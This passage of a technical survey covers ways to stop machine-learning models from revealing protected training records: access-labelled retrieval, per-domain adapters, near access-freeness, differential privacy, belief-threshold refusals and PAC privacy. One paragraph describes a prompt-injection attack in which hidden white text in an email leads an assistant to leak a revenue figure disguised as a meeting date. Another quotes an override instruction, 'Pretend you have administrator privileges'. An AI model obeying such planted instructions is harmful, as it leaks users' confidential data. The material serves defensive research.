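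One remedy is to treat all records that share a secret as a single unit and limit their combined effect. This works if the developer can find those records. Wutschitz and colleagues note that software for removing duplicates is imperfect, and that when people communicate and collaborate, their data may form large groups that the developer doesn't know about. A patient's diagnosis might appear in a doctor's letter, a relative's email and an insurance claim, with no words in common.

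Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions*, replace the independence assumption with a requirement that the observer have at least b bits of uncertainty about the whole dataset. They then search for the prior and the record that give the largest mutual information between that record and the output. In the four-patient example, b = 4 would mean that all 16 datasets were equally likely, which makes the labels independent. With b = 1, the observer might know that all four labels were the same, so any evidence about one patient would be evidence about all of them.

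A smaller b therefore covers more kinds of correlation but usually requires more noise. The calculation must search over probability distributions on whole datasets, and Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on simple noisy channels and sums, not on trained models. They argue that some minimum uncertainty is realistic for a large dataset. But a developer who relied on this assumption would have to choose b without knowing what each observer had already learned, and the guarantee would not cover an observer with less uncertainty than b.

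## Models built so that protected records cannot affect an answer

Differential privacy lets each record have a small effect on the answers, and its protection weakens when several records share a secret. A model that never uses the protected records has neither problem. Suppose a doctor may read the labels of patients 1, 2 and 3 but not patient 4's. The hospital could give the doctor a model that stores only the first three records. It would answer every query with their majority label, 1, so no number of queries could reveal anything about patient 4. However, it would be less accurate for people who resemble patient 4. For query B, the full model uses patients 1, 2 and 4 and answers 0, while the doctor's model answers 1.

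### Access labels on records

Wutschitz and colleagues apply this idea to machine-learning pipelines. They label each record with the users who may read it, and D_U is again the set of records that every member of a group U may read. Adding people to a group can only shrink this set. Their definition of noninterference covers only one query at a time, but the two designs they propose give more protection than it requires. The personalized approach trains a separate model for each group on D_U alone. The retrieval approach uses a single model, trained on public data, for everyone. When a query arrives, the system searches D_U for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

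Either system could run on a computer that holds only public data and D_U, so the earlier induction for permitted facts covers both designs for any sequence of queries.

The search has to stay within D_U from the start. If the system picked the ten best passages from all documents and then deleted the forbidden ones, a user who received only seven could infer that three forbidden passages matched the query.

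The group also has to include everyone who will see the answer, not only the person who asked. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an attack on an email assistant that checks only its owner's permissions. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. His email also contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, for the assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds the figure, $7 million, in her mailbox and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd and sends it. An assistant that could use only documents open to both Alice and Bob would not have had the figure, even if nobody noticed the hidden instruction.

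### What separation costs in accuracy

Wutschitz and colleagues compared their two designs with a public model that used no restricted documents and with a single model fine-tuned (trained further) on all of them. All four systems used the language model GPT-3. The documents were 39,708 journal articles from the publisher Elsevier and a collection of papers from the preprint server arXiv. The researchers treated each author as a user who could read all of their own articles.

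The task was to predict the rest of an article's abstract from its opening. The researchers scored the predictions by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model does about as well as someone choosing among ten equally likely words each time. The table gives results for a random sample of 50 abstracts when the models were given the first quarter of each.

| Design | Perplexity, Elsevier | Perplexity, arXiv | Noninterference |
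|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 10.2 | 11.8 | Yes |
| One model fine-tuned on all articles | 9.97 | 13.5 | No |
| A separate model for each group of authors | 8.39 | 10.3 | Yes |
| Retrieval from the authors' articles | 7.77 | 8.00 | Yes |

The last two designs could use the body of the article whose abstract they were predicting, which makes the task easier than writing about something new. On the full test sets, retrieval from the authors' other articles alone gave 9.50 and 10.4, against 10.5 and 12.1 for the public model. Retrieval from a random author's articles did slightly worse than the public model, so the gain came from relevant text, not just from a longer prompt.

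The single fine-tuned model was meant to represent a differentially private one. The researchers trained it without privacy protection, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered none, and argued that a private version could do no better. But on the arXiv papers, the fine-tuned model did worse than the public model it started from. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how good private fine-tuning can be, though it does show that strict separation is compatible with useful answers.

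Keeping a separate model for each group of users becomes impractical as the number of users grows, because n users can form 2ⁿ − 1 groups. Retrieval needs only one model, but it cannot always replace training. Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches a model about a field more effectively than retrieval does and allows shorter prompts.

They therefore propose that a user may use a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document in its training data. This simple rule forces a choice between covering more people and covering more documents. One of their methods chooses a group of users and a set of documents that everyone in the group may read, so that the number of users times the number of documents is as large as possible. Suppose a company has 100 employees, 10 documents that everyone may read and another 500 that only the 8 people in human resources may read. A model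 for everyone would give 100 × 10 = 1,000, and a model for human resources would give 8 × 510 = 4,080, so the method would choose the model for human resources. Microsoft offers a version of this approach in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own documents.

### A module for each group of records

Developers can avoid training a model for every group by training small parts separately and combining them when a query arrives. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) divide the training data into security domains, such as individual code repositories. They freeze the weights of a model trained on public data, then for each domain train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on only that domain's data. Fifty domains need 50 adapters, whereas a separate model for every combination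 of domains would require 2⁵⁰ models, more than a quadrillion.

A query comes with a list of the domains that the user may access. The system picks the most relevant adapters from that list, normally three, in one of these ways:

- If the user names a domain, the system consults a table, prepared in advance, of how well each adapter predicts text from each domain. It ignores the entries for adapters the user may not access.
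- Otherwise, it can turn a sample of the user's text into a list of numbers and compare that list with a similar one for each accessible domain.
- When there are very many domains, it can group similar domains beforehand, find the closest group and search only there.

The system then runs the chosen adapters and averages their predictions, giving more weight to those that have predicted the user's text well so far. Merging the adapters' weights into a single adapter needs less computation but worked less well.

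Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on comments from 50 Reddit forums and on 79 code repositories, using hundreds of randomly chosen access lists. On the Reddit data, access to a single forum lowered perplexity by 11.5% on average compared with the public model, and access to all 50 lowered it by about 38%. An ordinary model fine-tuned on everything lowered it by 48%. For code, full access lowered perplexity by 44% to 62%, depending on the programming language, compared with roughly 75% for the ordinary model. Separation therefore lost part of the benefit of training, but users with wide access still got most of it.

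The reported overhead was at most 1.9% more time per answer and 13% more memory per processor. These figures apply when three processors run the three adapters in parallel, so the total computation is about three times that of an ordinary model.

Differential privacy would be a poor substitute here because protecting a whole forum as a unit would multiply ε by the number of comments in it, which ranged from 3,000 to 900,000. But Tiwari and colleagues consider differential privacy the more natural choice when there are millions of users, each with a separate domain, because training an adapter per person would take too much compute.

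Later similar work includes *AdapterSwap* (2024), *Permissioned LLMs* (2025) and *AC-LoRA* (2025). In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify all three as designs with an adapter for each domain, and object that such fixed divisions scale poorly as the number of roles and permission levels grows.

### Gates that hold protected data back

Other recent designs let protected data into the model or the prompt and rely on training to keep it out of the answers. They often need fewer resources and are more flexible, but a proof of noninterference no longer follows from the system's structure.

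In one such system, by Sun and colleagues, the prompt contains a complete document, such as a medical record, but the user is allowed to see only some of its fields. While the model computes its answer, the system adjusts the model's internal activity in a few directions that its developers found to vary with permission level. In tests on a dataset of about 16,000 hospital documents, one model disclosed restricted information in 97% of answers with no protection, 9% when the prompt stated the rules, and none with the adjustment. For another model, the figures were 97%, 42% and 2.5%.

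When Sun and colleagues added instructions such as "Pretend you have administrator privileges", the adjusted version of the better-protected model leaked in 1% of cases. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an observer who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They say they do not aim to provide formal guarantees and recommend the method as an addition to ordinary access control.

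Vanagas and colleagues' capability gating reduces the network's capacity for some users, but it too leaves the restricted material inside the model. Their conditions concern average accuracy on test questions, so a restricted user might still get a correct answer to a particular question. They leave worst-case separation as an open problem. When they retested their chosen settings on fresh questions, the suppression shrank by half or more, and for cybersecurity the effect reversed. Average accuracy would be even less suitable as a measure for training records, because disclosing one record can harm the person it describes.

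*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, by Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), is a more complicated case. An organization trains a "revealing" adapter on its original records and a "defended" adapter on copies in which software has masked names, addresses and other personal details. A secret key at the start of the prompt selects the revealing adapter. Without a valid key, a small trained network called the gate selects the defended one.

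The trained gate reads only the model's internal state at the position of the key. In this type of model, later words cannot affect earlier positions, so nothing a user writes after the key can change the gate's choice. The gate's input is a single token from a finite vocabulary, so a developer can check every possible input. Such a check would prove that only the key unlocks the revealing adapter, but it would not protect against someone who stole the key.

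Even a perfect gate would not make this system noninterfering, because the defended adapter is trained on masked copies of the same protected records. A note that reads "[name], 36, the only lighthouse keeper in [place], has high blood pressure" may still identify the patient, and the masking software may miss some details. At best, the system could satisfy a release policy of noninterference modulo the masked text. That policy may be acceptable, but its protection depends on whether the masked text is safe to publish.

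### Answers close to those of a model that never saw the record

Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed near access-freeness in 2023 as a way to prevent copyright infringement. It allows a record to influence the model but compares each answer with what a "safe" model would have produced without access to that record. A model p satisfies the condition with parameter k if, for every protected work c, prompt x and output y,

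p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_c(y | x),

where safe_c is a model that never saw c. With k = 1, for instance, p can be at most twice as likely as the safe model to output a passage from c.

A developer can build such a model by splitting the data into two halves, with each work in only one half, and training a model on each. For every possible output, the combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities. These smaller probabilities add up to less than 1, so the combined model divides each by their total.

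*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) gives an example with ten possible next words. One model has memorized a passage, and it gives the next word in that passage a probability of 91% and each other word 1%. The other model never saw the passage and gives each word 10%. The smaller of the two probabilities is 10% for the memorized word and 1% for each other word, for a total of 19%. Dividing by this total gives the memorized word a probability of 53%. That is 5.3 times its probability under the model that never saw the passage, so k is about 2.4 for this prompt.

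The value of k depends on how much the two models differ, and the formula allows it to be very large. Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a combined model built this way can return a protected work word for word in response to one prompt. The prompt need only state the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

The proof uses a contrived training method that stores every work in a lookup table, indexed by its ideas. This method defeats the protection even when the two models are combined by taking the smaller probability for each text. Suppose the model trained on the half of the data containing the work returns it with probability 1, and the other model produces it with probability one in a billion. The smaller value is then one in a billion for the work and zero for everything else, so dividing by the total gives the work a probability of 1. The condition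 still holds with k of about 30, but the combined model always reproduces the work.

A single prompt is enough for this result, so limiting the number of queries would not help. Cohen also proves a theorem about multiple prompts, where k is fixed and the same for every prompt. However small k is, a model can satisfy the condition and still let a user reconstruct the entire training set with high probability, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the length of the dataset and with 1/k.

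For example, if the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip and k = 0.1, the protected model may give either answer a probability of up to 53.6%. Its answer to each prompt could therefore be biased toward the true value of a different bit of the training data. One answer reveals almost nothing, but after about 1,100 repetitions of the same prompt, the more common answer matches the bit 99% of the time.

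Both theorems show only what the definition permits, so they do not establish how ordinary models behave. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. However, even with a fixed k, it does not guarantee protection over a sequence of queries unless someone separately limits how much the answers reveal in total.

Cohen's own definition covers everything a user does with a model, over any number of prompts, and compares it with a "clean room" in which the model never saw the work. The definition requires that a user who would rarely copy a protected work in the clean room also rarely does so in reality. Differentially private training satisfies this definition if no protected work appears in more than one training record, either as a copy or as a derivative such as a parody. The chance of copying is then at most about e^ε · β · N, where β is the chance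 in the clean room and N is the number of protected works in the data. With ε = 5, 200,000 works and a β of one in a billion, the limit is about 3%. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest because the limit grows with N.

### Near access-freeness for fine-tuned models

Segal and colleagues found that the usual method gives poor guarantees for fine-tuned language models. In a test with summaries of mathematics papers, the bound for 1% of prompts allowed a word's probability to rise by a factor of about 109,000 or more. Memorization was part of the reason. When one of the two models being compared puts nearly all its probability on a single word, its probabilities for all other words have to fall, so the models appear to differ greatly on every word.

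Their method first divides each word's probability by a typical value, the geometric mean over all words. In the ten-word example, this alone reduces the memorized word's final probability from 53% to 15%. By default, each of the two models keeps its own values for only ten words at each step, and the method resets the rest to the relative probabilities they had before fine-tuning. The combined model then takes the smaller values as before.

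The researchers tested this on invented names paired with random ten-digit identity numbers. Given a name, an attacker recovered the whole number 73% of the time from an unprotected model, 15% of the time from a model protected by the usual form of near access-freeness, and less than 0.1% of the time from a model protected by the new method. On three other datasets, the model protected by the new method predicted the next word of fresh text at least as accurately as the unprotected model. Protection was less complete for ordinary text. When an attacker supplied the beginning of a training passage about mathematics, the protected model produced the correct next word 46% of the time, compared with 38% for passages outside the training data.

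The theorems in this work limit how much more likely a single predicted word can become. They do not limit a whole trace, so these small per-word bounds can add up over a long passage or many prompts. The method considerably reduces leakage from fine-tuned models, but it does not provide the kind of guarantee that separate adapters or retrieval can.

### Wrong labels, copies and settings chosen with all the data

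A proof of noninterference takes the access labels as given. If someone shares a confidential folder with the whole company by mistake, the system may use it in answers to everyone, and the proof is still valid. Bhatt and colleagues list detecting incorrect permissions as future work. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that an attacker could also exploit the labels by quietly giving someone access to a false document, which the model would then use in its answers to that person.

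Copies cause a similar problem. Suppose a doctor's letter is confidential, but a colleague has pasted its main paragraph, which includes the patient's diagnosis, into a report that all staff may read. The paragraph is now part of D_U for every member of staff, so an answer that repeats it complies with noninterference. The diagnosis is only as private as its least protected copy, and the model may make that copy much easier to find.

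Retrieval keeps restricted documents out of the model's weights only if the public training data did not include them. Wutschitz and colleagues used only arXiv papers from after October 2021 because GPT-3 might have learned from earlier ones. Near access-freeness needs an even stronger assumption, that near-copies of a record do not end up in both halves of the data. If they do, both models may memorize the record, and taking the smaller of their two probabilities no longer suppresses it. Segal and colleagues suggest putting similar records in the same half, which requires finding them first.

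Protected records can also influence a system through decisions its developers make using all the data. Tiwari and colleagues studied how many adapters to combine by measuring performance on all 50 forums. If a developer chose the number for a deployed system this way, the choice would depend on forums that some users may not access, so the system would violate strict noninterference. A setting with five possible values can reveal at most log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits on average, no matter how many queries an observer sends, because everything else in the answers depends only on permitted data. Those bits could still include a patient's label, which may take only one bit.

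The gate that groups similar domains in advance has the same flaw, because it forms the groups using every domain, including those a given user may not access. A change in a forbidden domain could move two permitted domains into different groups, so the system would choose different adapters and the user might get a different answer. With 50 domains sorted into ten groups, the grouping could in principle carry up to about 144 bits. Comparing the query directly with each accessible domain avoids this problem, and Tiwari and colleagues found that it adds no noticeable delay with up to tens of thousands of domains. A developer can choose settings such as the number of adapters using only public data, or list the chosen values in the release policy as facts that every user may learn.

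## Limiting total leakage with noise, refusals and belief tracking

Separating the data protects a record, but it also prevents the model from learning from that record. A hospital that wants its model to learn from protected records must let them affect the answers, so it has to limit how much the answers reveal in total.

### One budget for the weights, or a budget for each answer

Developers can apply differential privacy at two points. In private training, they add noise while the model learns, so the weights themselves are differentially private. In private prediction, they train an ordinary model, keep its weights secret and randomize each answer.

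The usual method of private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, ordinary training takes a small batch of records, works out how each one would change the weights, and combines the changes. DP-SGD shrinks any change larger than a fixed size C to size C before combining them. It then adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σC to the total, which makes the effect of any single record hard to detect.

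If the finished weights are ε-differentially private, so is every trace that follows from them. For any observer's strategy,

Pr[τ | D] = Σ_W Pr[W | D] · Pr[τ | W] ≤ e^ε · Σ_W Pr[W | D′] · Pr[τ | W] = e^ε · Pr[τ | D′].

The guarantee is the same for any number of queries, including adaptive ones, and it still holds if the developer publishes the weights. It fails if the deployed system also uses the records in another way, such as by retrieving them, because the trace would then depend on D as well as W.

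In private prediction, each answer uses up part of a limited privacy budget. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its answers, each given the answers before it. Changing one record changes each of these conditional probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so it changes the probability of a trace of k answers by a factor of at most e^(kε). For 1,000 answers at ε = 0.1, the total is ε = 100, which lets the odds change by a factor of more than 10⁴³ and so provides no protection.

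Simple addition assumes that every answer shifts the odds as far as possible in the same direction. In practice, answers partly cancel, as when eight 1s and two 0s from the noisy four-patient model changed the odds by 3⁶ and not 3¹⁰. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove the advanced composition theorem. Together, k adaptive answers satisfy the weaker definition of differential privacy, with a small δ and

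ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The last term limits the average shift, and the term with the square root allows for random variation around it. With 1,000 answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the square-root term is about 15.2 and the last term is about 10.5. Their total, about 25.7, is far lower than 100 but still allows the odds to change by a factor of about 140 billion. To keep the total at 1, each answer could have an ε of only 0.0063, or 0.0002 if there were a million answers.

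A model that protected a yes-or-no answer by sometimes flipping it could then give its true answer only 50.2% of the time, even with the budget for 1,000 queries. PATE reduces this loss of accuracy by splitting the records into separate groups, training a model on each group and publishing the models' vote with noise added. One record can change only one vote, so the noise usually doesn't change the result when the majority is large. Zhu and colleagues tested this approach on six tasks, with a fixed total budget and whichever number of groups, from 25 to 500, worked best. As the number of queries grew, its answers became no better than random guessing.

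### How accurate privately trained models are

A privately trained model never runs out of budget, but it is usually less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best result that Zhu and colleagues cite for private training from scratch is 72.32% accuracy at ε = 1. Their own model trained without privacy reached 97.37%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the corresponding figures were 43.33% at ε = 3 and 84.02% without privacy.

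Starting from a model trained on public photographs closes most of the gap, with 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. The guarantee then covers only the records used in the private stage, so it doesn't protect people whose pictures are in the public collection.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was then the largest language model with public weights trained with differential privacy from the start. Its developers detected no memorization in their tests, but they report that models trained this way are still less useful than ordinary ones.

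Some of this loss may be unavoidable with DP-SGD. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that the method cannot combine very little noise with strong protection. For one pass through the data in 1,000 steps, either the noise level σ is at least 0.27, or an observer can test whether a given record was in the data with false alarm and miss rates both below 28%. The required noise falls very slowly as the number of steps grows, and with a million steps σ must still be at least 0.19. In their experiments, noise at these levels substantially reduced accuracy.

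This theorem assumes an observer who sees every noisy update during training, and Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limitation to that assumption rather than to the algorithm. A customer who only sends queries sees much less, so a guarantee for that customer might need less noise.

### Refusing a query when any possible answer reveals too much

Differential privacy does not require the developer to know what an observer believes. In contrast, the system in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2011) models each querier's beliefs. It gives exact answers, but refuses any query that could push a belief past a threshold. It was designed for people who keep their personal data on their own server and let advertisers or apps query it.

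In their main example, Bob does not want an advertiser to become more than 20% sure of his birthday. The server numbers the days of the year from 0 to 364 and assumes that the advertiser considers them equally likely. On day 260, the advertiser asks whether Bob's birthday is within the week (days 260 to 266). "Yes" would leave seven days, each with a probability of about 14%, and "no" would leave 358. Neither answer would make any day more than 20% likely, so the server truthfully answers "no".

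The next day, the advertiser asks about days 261 to 267. Bob was born on day 270, so the true answer is again "no", which would leave 357 possible birthdays. But "yes" would leave only day 267, because the earlier answer ruled out the others. If the server checked only the true answer, it would answer for Bob and refuse for someone born on day 267, so refusing would reveal that person's birthday. The server therefore has to refuse in both cases.

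For the same reason, it must check every possible secret, not just the real one. In an example from *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies*, a set of slides on the same work, a website asks whether a user is between 24 and 30, and "yes" would raise only one age, 27, above the user's limit of 15%. A server that checked only the user's real age would refuse only for 27-year-olds. The correct rule is to answer only if

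Pr[s | earlier answers and a] ≤ t

for every possible answer a and every possible secret s, where t is the threshold. Like a simulatable auditor, a server that follows this rule reveals nothing by refusing.

After each answer, the server updates the belief by Bayes' rule and checks the next query against the updated belief. The threshold therefore holds after every possible trace, however the querier chooses their questions. This is stricter than the auditing rule for the four patients, which only prevented the querier from becoming certain of a label and let the probability that patient 1 is positive rise from 50% to 75%. With a threshold of 70% for each label, the system would refuse query A at the start.

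Exact calculations quickly become impractical. In the slides, one query increases the number of regions in a simple belief about birthdays from three to 18. Mardziel and colleagues replace complicated regions with simpler shapes and keep upper and lower limits on the probabilities inside them. This method may overestimate a querier's certainty but never underestimates it, so the system may refuse harmless queries but does not answer harmful ones.

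*What's the Over/Under?* (Sweet, Calderón Trilla et al., 2018) gives an example in which someone asks about the location of a ship. The querier could become at most 2.6% sure of the exact position, but an estimate based on rectangles gives 3.6%, so a system with a 3% threshold would refuse unnecessarily. Testing 1,000 random positions lowers the estimate to 2.8%, but with only 90% confidence. Counting positions that definitely fit the answer lowers it from 3.6% to 3.2% with certainty.

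The guarantee depends on the belief the system starts with. It can start with a range of beliefs, such as all those in which ages run from 30 to 60 and no age is more than twice as likely as another. The threshold then holds for every querier whose belief is in that range. It may not hold for someone who has heard the user's age from a friend. Mardziel and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy avoids this danger and gives some protection against people who pool their answers. But they argue that for queries about one individual's data, it often requires so much noise that the answers are useless.

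*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) extends belief thresholds to policies that name the users they apply to. For instance, a database owner can require that everyone outside a list of doctors remain less than 60% sure of a diagnosis. This rule limits each user's belief separately, so it does not by itself limit what users could infer together.

A trained model is much harder to handle this way. The system would have to work out how a model trained on each possible dataset would answer, and the query language of Mardziel and colleagues does not even allow multiplying one variable by another. A belief threshold could also block a useful medical finding because of what it implies about Ann, even if her record played no part in it.

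### Fitting the noise to what an observer already believes

Zhu and colleagues also track an observer's beliefs, but their system adds noise instead of refusing. They make the calculation manageable by allowing only 128 possible training sets.

Their method is based on PAC privacy, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Xiao and Devadas introduced it in *PAC Privacy* (2022), which proves that limiting the mutual information between a dataset and an output limits the success of any attack. Suppose a guess about the dataset would be right half the time without the output. If the mutual information is at most B, the chance p of being right after seeing the output must satisfy

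p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ B.

B is in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. When B is small, p can be at most about ½ + √(B/2).

The developer forms 128 candidate training sets from a pool of records, placing each record in exactly 64 of them at random. The developer secretly picks one candidate as the real training set, with equal probability. A separate model is then trained on each candidate. The random seeds are fixed and may be public. The observer may know the whole pool, every candidate and the training method, but not which candidate is real.

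When a query arrives, the system does the following:

1. It runs all 128 models and measures how much their answers differ, weighting each candidate by the probability that a perfect observer would now give it.
2. It adds noise to the real model's answer. The noise is large enough to keep the mutual information between this answer and the real training set to at most b, the budget for the query.
3. It returns the label with the highest score after the noise.
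4. It updates the probability of each candidate, in case the observer has learned something.

The update is an application of Bayes' rule:

P_new(s) ∝ P_old(s) · exp(−½ (r − M(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − M(s))).

Here, s is a candidate, M(s) is its model's answer, r is the noisy answer, and Σ describes the noise. Candidates whose models gave answers close to r become more probable.

If all 128 candidate models agree, the answer reveals nothing about which one is real, and the system adds no noise. If they disagree, the noise depends on how they split. The table shows how often the system would return the real model's label on the first query when the models split between only two labels.

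| Models giving each label | Budget b = 2⁻⁴ | Budget b = 2⁻⁸ | Budget b = 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 and 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 127 and 1 | 98% | 69% | 50.005% |
| 112 and 16 | 70% | 55% | 50.001% |
| 64 and 64 | 64% | 54% | 50.001% |

With the smallest budget, the system answers exactly when the models are unanimous and practically tosses a coin when even one of them disagrees.

Fitting the noise to the starting probabilities every time would not protect against an adaptive observer. Suppose earlier answers have convinced the observer that the real training set is either candidate 1 or candidate 2, with equal probability. The observer then sends a query that model 1 answers differently from the other 127 models. Under the starting probabilities, the models almost always agree, so the system would add little noise. But the two models this observer still considers possible disagree,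 so the answer could reveal about 30 times its budget. Zhu and colleagues fit the noise to the updated probabilities, which reflect this disagreement, so their system adds more noise.

### Why the budgets add up

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information. If S is the real training set and R₁ to R_T are the noisy answers,

I(S; R₁, …, R_T) = I(S; R₁) + I(S; R₂ | R₁) + … + I(S; R_T | R₁, …, R_{T−1}).

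Each term is the information a new answer adds for someone who already has the earlier ones. Limiting I(S; R₂), the information in the second answer alone, is not enough, as the exclusive-or model showed.

Zhu and colleagues first prove that the system's probabilities equal those of a perfect observer who has seen the same trace. The noise therefore limits the new information to b after every possible trace, so each term in the sum, which averages over traces, is also at most b. The observer's choice of query adds no information, provided that it depends on the real training set only through earlier answers. The total after T answers is therefore at most bT.

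Earlier work on PAC privacy obtained total leakage proportional to T, but only for queries fixed in advance or for a system that drew a new training set for every query. For adaptive queries about the same training set, the previous theorem either gave a total that grew with T² or required as much noise as a worst-case guarantee.

Mutual information grows in proportion to T, but an attacker's advantage over guessing grows with the square root of the mutual information, and therefore with √T, like one term in the advanced composition theorem. A hundred times as many queries give an attacker about ten times the advantage. At b = 2⁻³² nats, a million answers total 0.00023 nats, so an attacker who would otherwise be right half the time can be right at most 51.08% of the time.

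### A million answers about CIFAR-10

With this budget, the system correctly classified 87.79% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on other tasks, including predicting incomes from census data and judging whether IMDb film reviews were positive. The table lists the loss from training on half the pool and the loss from noise separately.

| Task | Model trained on the whole pool | Half the pool, no noise | Noisy labels, b = 2⁻³² | Noisy scores, b = 2⁻³² |
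|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 87.39% | 87.17% | 85.84% | 50.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.37% | 95.80% | 87.79% | 33.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.02% | 77.79% | 56.11% | 31.61% |
| IMDb reviews | 87.10% | 85.13% | 69.10% | 50.04% |

The method works well on CIFAR-10 because models trained on different halves of the data usually give the same label. But their confidence scores for each label almost always differ slightly. Protecting the scores took so much noise that the system's accuracy on the two tasks with only two labels fell to chance.

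Zhu and colleagues then attacked their own system. Their attacker knew all 128 candidates, queried the system with pictures from the pool and used the best possible rule for deciding which ones were in the real training set. After a million answers at b = 2⁻³², it was right 49.85% of the time, no better than guessing. At b = 2⁻¹², a much larger budget, it was right 74% of the time after 100,000 answers and every time after 600,000. Adding noise to each answer therefore does not prevent complete disclosure if the budget is too large for the number of queries. The attacker chose pictures at random, and a better strategy might have been right more often, though still within the proven limit.

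A private prediction system has to stop answering when its total leakage reaches the limit, but its answers can be used to train a model that has no such limit. Zhu and colleagues used their system to label 210,000 public photographs, kept the 40% of labels that a statistical test identified as reliable, and trained a new model on them. The new model reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than the system that had supplied the labels. Because it learned about the protected pool only from those answers, its developers could publish it and let people query it without limit, and membership inference would succeed at most 50.49% of the time. This method requires a large public collection that resembles the private one.

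### What an average over 128 training sets leaves unprotected

The success rate of 51.08% applies to every record in the pool, but it is an average over the choice of training set and the random noise, so an unlucky trace could reveal much more. Becoming certain whether one person's record was used takes 0.69 nats of information. Since the average leakage is at most 0.00023 nats, this can happen in at most about one case in 3,000. That risk is small for one person, but a limit on the odds for every trace, as in ε-differential privacy, would rule it out. Zhu and colleagues match their result to differential privacy with ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.00001, but only for the success rate of membership inference starting from even odds, and they note that the two guarantees have different meanings.

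The theorem also assumes that the observer starts with equal probabilities for all 128 candidates and learns about the choice only from the answers. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, warn that such assumptions are about what an attacker knows, and that later disclosures can make them false. In one of their examples, every entry in a table of people and features is a fair coin flip, as the privacy analysis assumes. An attacker who already knows one person's features uses them as the weights in a statistical query. With 100 people and 10,000 features, that person's secret label shifts the result up or down by 10,000, while everyone else's data typically shifts it by about 1,000. Noise based on the average case would be around 100, far too little to hide the label.

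Similar knowledge would also weaken the protection offered by the system with 128 candidates. If ten people revealed whether the developer had used their records, an observer who knew the list of candidates could usually tell which one was real, and so work out everyone else's membership without sending a query. Someone who knew less might narrow the list to two candidates and choose queries on which those two disagree. The system's noise would then be too small, because it would be set without accounting for this outside information. Keeping the candidates secret would make both attacks much harder, but the proof does not take secrecy into account.

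A hospital would also have to create the uncertainty about membership by leaving about half of its pool out of the real training set. If it used every record, as developers normally do, the observer would have no membership to guess, but might still want to know what the records contained. The proof does not address this directly, because it assumes the observer already knows what is in the pool.

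For example, suppose a patient's diagnosis appears in ten records in the pool. There is about an 88% chance that each of the 128 candidates contains at least one of them. If every model learned the diagnosis from the copies in its training data, all of them would disclose it in response to the same query. The system would add no noise, and the measured leakage would be zero, because the answer would not help identify the real candidate. But an observer who had not known the diagnosis would still learn it.

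The experiments cover only classification, where a model picks one label from a short list. A language model makes a new choice for every word or part of a word, and models trained on different data would rarely agree on every choice. If each of 500 such choices counted as a query, a budget for a million queries would cover only 2,000 answers. Zhu and colleagues leave longer text to future work. The method would also need an enormous amount of computation for a large language model, because the developer must train 128 models and run all of them for every query. Running them in parallel keeps the delay short but does not reduce the total computation.

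The theorem describes a single trace and a single set of probabilities, so a developer who serves many customers must also decide whose beliefs to track. If the developer kept a separate set for each account, a group could use one account to narrow down the candidates, then ask the question that distinguishes between the rest from a new account, for which the system would still assign equal probability to all 128. A shared set would cover everyone who might pool their answers, but the system would have to process each answer before choosing the noise for the next one, and all customers would draw on the same budget.

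## Proving the property for a trained model

Noise and refusals limit what an observer learns by changing the model's answers. A developer could instead keep the answers as they are and prove that they would have been the same if a protected record had been different. Computer scientists have long proved such statements about ordinary programs. Even with a theorem about definitions, such as the one Naumann checked by machine, someone still has to prove that a particular program satisfies those definitions.

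### Two copies of one program

Noninterference compares two runs, but most verification tools examine one run at a time. In self-composition, the analyst joins two copies of a program into one, gives both the same public inputs but possibly different secrets, and uses the tool to try to prove that their outputs always match. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) credits Barthe and colleagues with using it to verify noninterference. For the four-patient model, the joined program would take eight labels, four for each copy.

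HyperLTL is a logic for such comparisons. It combines operators such as "always" and "until" with the phrases "for every run" and "there is a run". *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021) expresses noninterference in it roughly as

∀π ∀π′: G(in(π) = in(π′)) → G(out(π) = out(π′)),

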